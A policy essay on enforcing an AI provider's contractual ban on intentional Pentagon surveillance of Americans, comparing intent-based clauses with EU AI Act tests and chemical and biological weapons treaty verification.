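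In March 2026, a group of OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They did so in their personal capacities. Customer pressure can work for or against firm limits. The consumers who left ChatGPT wanted firmer limits on the Pentagon, while a defense contractor that drops Claude to protect its own business makes firm limits more expensive.

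This pressure works best for changing the wording of a restriction, because the public can read it. Enforcing the restriction requires someone to reveal a breach, as The Guardian's sources did before Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200.

Congress can end a program's funding, which employees and reporters cannot do. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency was developing Total Information Awareness, a program to search commercial and government records for signs of terrorist plots. After newspapers described it, Senator Wyden led an effort to restrict its use on Americans, and Congress ended its funding in September 2003, although no court had ruled against it. The law that ended the funding also let work on some of the tools continue under a classified program, on condition that agencies use them only for military operations abroad or for foreign intelligence gathered wholly overseas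 or wholly against people who are not U.S. citizens.

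## Rules that do not require proof of intent

To enforce its surveillance clause, OpenAI would have to see enough of an analyst's work to determine her intent, and have some power over the Pentagon. The word "intentionally" creates only the need to determine intent. A company that banned surveillance outright would still need to see how its model was being used, and its customer could still retaliate. How much easier enforcement would become without the word depends on what replaces it.

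### Five versions of the clause

A drafter could replace OpenAI's sentence with any of these:

1. A ban on an act: "The system shall not analyze purchased location data."
2. A ban on an effect: "The system shall not produce a record of a U.S. person's movements."
3. A knowledge standard, borrowed from export controls: "Nobody shall use the system to analyze people's movements while aware of a high probability that they include U.S. persons."
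4. A presumption: "If a search returns a U.S. person's movements, the Department intended that result unless it proves otherwise."
5. A limit on users: "No intelligence agency shall use the system, and nobody shall use it on such an agency's behalf."

The table shows how each version applies to the analyst in the phone-data case who wants to find foreign couriers and knows that some of the million phones belong to Americans.

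| Version | Does her search breach it? | What OpenAI must prove | Who could observe it | Legitimate work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Yes | The system analyzed the purchased file | OpenAI, if her request passes through its servers | All analysis of bought location data, even on foreign phones |
| Effect | Yes | A travel history in the results belongs to an American | Anyone who has the results and can work out whose phone it is | Searches of mixed data, unless someone removes the Americans first |
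| Knowledge | Yes | She knew that the file very probably included Americans | An auditor who sees what the seller told her | Searches of files known to be mixed, even for foreign targets |
| Presumption | Only if the Pentagon can't prove that she wanted couriers | An American's travel history is in the results | An auditor for the results, the Pentagon for her purpose | Honest searches with poor records |
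| User | Only if she works for an intelligence agency or on its behalf | Who employs her and who asked for the search | OpenAI for accounts, the Pentagon for requests passed between offices | Everything the excluded agencies do, however harmless |

The ban on an act is the easiest to check, because one log entry can be enough to prove a violation, but it is also easy to avoid. The analyst could use card payments instead of location data, or have another program pick out the suspicious journeys and use OpenAI's system only to write them up. A drafter could list more acts, but each addition would block more harmless work.

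A ban on effects follows the harm more closely, since the 20 Americans lose the same privacy whatever the analyst intended. But nobody could comply with it perfectly. Suppose a filter removes 95% of the American phones before the search, leaving 500. If the system flags one phone in 500, there is still a 63% chance that at least one American appears on the list. Identifying the American phones would also require a program to check where each phone spends its nights, which is part of what the ban was meant to prevent. A workable ban would require reasonable steps to remove Americans but allow some failures.

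The knowledge standard would cover the courier search, but also almost any search of a large commercial dataset, because experienced analysts know that such data usually includes some Americans. The Pentagon would probably resist this standard nearly as strongly as a ban on the act itself.

With a presumption, the rule still depends on purpose, but the party that has the evidence must prove what the purpose was. Under Singapore's drug law, for example, anyone caught with more than two grams of pure heroin is presumed to be trafficking unless he proves that he had it for another reason. That is harsh on a defendant who may go to prison, but it is easier to defend in a contract with a government department, which has the analyst's orders and emails and risks losing only the contract. The Pentagon would still have to show secret evidence to a judge or auditor with a security clearance.

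A rule that ignores intent avoids the problem of innocent and guilty queries that look alike, but whoever enforces it must still be able to read the queries. Google reportedly can't see requests or answers on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the first four versions would do little for it there.

### The EU's test of objective or effect

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans some manipulative systems even if nobody meant to manipulate anyone. The ban applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The distortion must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), intent to distort behavior is enough to meet the "objective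 or effect" condition, but it is not required.

The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that a company designs to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot pushes some users to exercise excessively without rest or water, and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the ban can apply even though the company meant to improve users' health. The company could face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

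The effect test applies only if there is a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behavior. The Commission also exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. Surveillance law has a similar exception for incidental collection, based on what the intelligence agency meant to collect, but the Commission's exception depends on precautions that an inspector can check.

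Even the word "purposefully" doesn't require proof of a person's intent. The Commission interprets it as describing techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choices, or that objectively aim to. A system can meet this description without any human intending it, for instance because it learned manipulation from its training data. A contract could similarly define "intentionally" by how a search works. A search that sorts phones by nationality and keeps the American ones would then count as intentional surveillance, whatever the analyst said about it.

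The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The Act would not protect an American whom the Pentagon tracked, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Another part of the Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, hiring and border control. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. An inspector can therefore find the intended purpose by reading these materials, without having to prove anyone's state of mind. Providers of high-risk systems must also assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", defined as use outside the intended purpose that can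 result from predictable human behavior.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid these duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. By that standard, Google's statement that its system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance would do little to exempt it if the rest of the deal provided for such work. The guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, and the duties for high-risk uses such as policing apply only from December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

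An amendment passed in July 2026 combines a purpose test with a test of safeguards. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The text, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies differently to companies that supply such systems and companies that use them.

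A supplier breaks the rule if producing the images is the system's intended purpose, or if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards could include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A user breaks the rule only by using the system "for the purpose of" making the images. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the ban on use does not cover accidental images or people who use a badly protected system for lawful work.

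A regulator can check the supplier's side of this rule by trying to make the system produce a forbidden image, without reading any user's conversations. The same approach could work on a classified network, where testers with clearances could give invented phone data to a copy of OpenAI's system and see whether it picks out the Americans. If it did, OpenAI would have to improve its safeguards, regardless of what real analysts had asked the system to do. The analogy is imperfect because a forbidden image is usually recognizable, while a travel history may not reveal whose it is. It is also too early to know how well regulators will enforce the bans.

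### Chemical weapons: types and quantities

Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem with chemicals. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore defines chemical weapons partly by purpose. The definition, in the text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, covers toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", which include industry, medicine and law enforcement. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

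A government must meet both conditions. If it says that it keeps ten tonnes of a nerve agent for medical research, it has to explain why it needs that much. Other countries can reject the explanation without proving that anyone planned an attack.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out the inspections under verification rules that differ for three schedules, or lists, of chemicals and for other chemical plants. Sarin is on Schedule 1, and a country may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined. Phosgene, a former war gas now used to make plastics, is on Schedule 3, and a country may produce it in bulk if it declares the plants.

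Thiodiglycol, which goes into pen ink but can also be turned into mustard gas, is on Schedule 2. The checks on it work as follows:

1. The government declares each plant that makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne a year.
2. If the amount is above ten tonnes, inspectors can visit.
3. They compare the plant's purchases, output and sales with its equipment and stocks, and may take samples.
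4. If a plant bought 100 tonnes and its ink accounts for only 60, its managers have to explain the other 40.

The missing 40 tonnes might have leaked or gone into another product, so the shortfall does not prove that anyone made a weapon. But inspectors can use it to decide which plant to investigate and what to ask there.

This system works best on large industrial programs at declared sites. In September 2017 the inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Accounting by the tonne would never detect the small amount of nerve agent needed for an assassination.

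The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list Novichok agents until members added them in 2020, but the treaty already prohibited using them as weapons. Its definition of a toxic chemical, in the text published by the University of Oslo, includes any chemical that can kill or harm through its action on life processes, however it is made. A ban limited to listed chemicals would not have covered Novichok agents before 2020.

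Chlorine is too common to control by quantity. The organization's investigators concluded that in 2018, five years after Syria joined the treaty, the Syrian air force dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma, killing 43 people. The attack itself was the evidence that the chlorine was meant for use as a weapon.

Governments have also been reluctant to use the treaty's strongest tool, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at a suspicious site, declared or not, in another member's territory. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may prompt a demand to inspect its own sites. A provider with a contractual right to audit the Pentagon might hesitate for similar reasons.

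### A purpose ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, uses a similar test. It bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. But it has no inspectors and does not legally require its members to make regular declarations. They exchange some information voluntarily, and a member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

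The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and defense laboratories. The first objection has some force. A small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, and the same tanks can produce a vaccine or a weapon, so quantity is weaker evidence of purpose than it is for most chemicals. Inspections alone therefore don't explain the difference between the two treaties' records. Still,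 the Soviet program shows that a purpose test achieves little when nobody has a right to ask for the evidence.

An AI deployment is like biology in one respect, because a user can copy a list of phones in a second and analyze it elsewhere. But if the system logs every request, an auditor can count those requests more precisely than an inspector can weigh chemicals. Access to the log therefore mostly determines whether the clause resembles the chemical treaty or the biological one.

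### Excluding the intelligence agencies

OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its service, a restriction based on who the user is. Laperruque calls it meaningful because these agencies buy a lot of data, have access to foreign intelligence surveillance, and, in the NSA's case, have a history of legally dubious mass surveillance. It is also simple to apply because OpenAI would not need to read any queries. It could refuse to create accounts for the NSA, and an NSA employee who logged in would be breaking the rule whatever she asked.

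The exclusion does not cover everyone who might track Americans. US Special Operations Command, which bought the Muslim prayer app's location data, is not an intelligence agency. Military units outside the agencies also do intelligence work, and Laperruque asks how much access there will be in joint task forces that include intelligence agency staff. The exclusion also prevents an NSA analyst from using AI to translate a foreign news article.

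An excluded agency could also ask an office with access to run a search for it. OpenAI would see an authorized user making an ordinary request. The number of people an agency could ask may be growing, since the Pentagon has approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

The contract could reduce this risk by banning use "on behalf of" an excluded agency and requiring each user to record who asked for the search and who received the results. Auditors could then compare those records with the excluded agency's files. They would not need to decide why the agency wanted the list, but they would need access to both offices. If the agency asked informally and the user did not record the request, the auditors might find nothing.

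The exclusion also may not last, because the two parties can end it by signing a new agreement. The contract language OpenAI has published does not include the exclusion, and outsiders can't tell how the contract defines an intelligence agency.

### In defense of intent qualifiers

An intent qualifier protects people who make honest mistakes. If the seller wrongly labeled an American's phone as foreign, a ban on effects, regardless of intent, would put the Pentagon in breach for an error it could not have detected. Staff would also have a reason to hide accidents if every accident counted as a breach.

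Intent rules also permit lawful uses of dual-use technology. A treaty that banned chlorine outright would have harmed public health more than it helped disarmament, and no government would have signed it. EU legislators similarly chose not to ban every system capable of producing intimate images, because the same capabilities have medical and other lawful uses.

Qualifiers also express blame more accurately. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". An analyst who stalks an American deserves more blame than one whose search for couriers happened to include him. This difference matters a great deal when a court decides whether to send someone to prison, but less in a contract meant to protect privacy, because the American's travel history is just as exposed either way. A contract could use purpose to decide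 how serious a breach is without making purpose a condition of every breach.

A rule about purpose can also cover methods that nobody anticipated, as the Chemical Weapons Convention covered Novichok agents. A list of forbidden datasets would soon be out of date, but a ban on tracking Americans would still apply to an analyst who found a new way to track them.

The most practical defense of a restriction that depends on intent is that a customer may refuse anything stricter. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance and, within days, accepted OpenAI's sentence on intentional surveillance. A narrow promise may be better than none, especially if the customer would otherwise choose a supplier with no restrictions.

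But the word "intentionally" may not have decided the outcome. OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their agreement before they added the word, and the two companies' negotiations differed in other ways. The Pentagon has also accepted limits that do not depend on intent, such as the exclusion of its intelligence agencies. According to OpenAI's account to The Intercept, the Pentagon also dropped its request for "minimal refusal rates". These concessions suggest some room to negotiate, but not that the Pentagon would have accepted a strict ban on surveillance. A weak clause can also do harm if it reassures employees and the public so much that they stop pressing for a better one.

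### Combining intent with observable evidence

The chemical treaty's test of types and quantities could be adapted for data. In the phone-data case, a search that ignores nationality should return about 20 Americans among its 2,000 phones. A result of 40 would be unlikely to be chance, since a search that flagged one phone in 500 at random would find 40 or more Americans only about once in 20,000 tries. An automated check could report the number of apparent Americans without showing anyone their travel histories.

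Forty Americans would not prove that the analyst was looking for them. The couriers' usual route might simply be popular with American tourists. But she could point to the route, and an auditor could check it. The clause might combine such a check with a ban on intentional surveillance in four steps:

1. The analyst records her target and her reasons before searching, as FBI agents must for some searches.
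2. The system removes phones that appear to be American, unless a named official approves keeping them.
3. If the results still include more Americans than the stated purpose would explain, a cleared auditor asks why.
4. If the Pentagon has no good answer, the contract treats the search as intentional.

The analyst looking for couriers would have a foreign target on record and could easily explain her results. Her colleague who wanted to track Americans would have to invent a target, get an official to approve keeping the American phones, and run searches consistent with the invented target.

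Combining an intent rule with a threshold check works better than the intent rule alone if honest users seldom trigger the check or can easily explain themselves when they do. It works better than the check alone because users can't comply just by staying below the threshold. For example, if an analyst split one search into ten so that none returned records on too many Americans, each search would pass the check, but the splitting would be evidence of her intent.

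The combination adds little if the misuse is too small to stand out, as when an analyst wants to follow one American and has a plausible foreign target nearby. It also fails if the Pentagon chooses the auditor and can overrule her. If almost every honest search triggers an inquiry, officials will start approving explanations without reading them.
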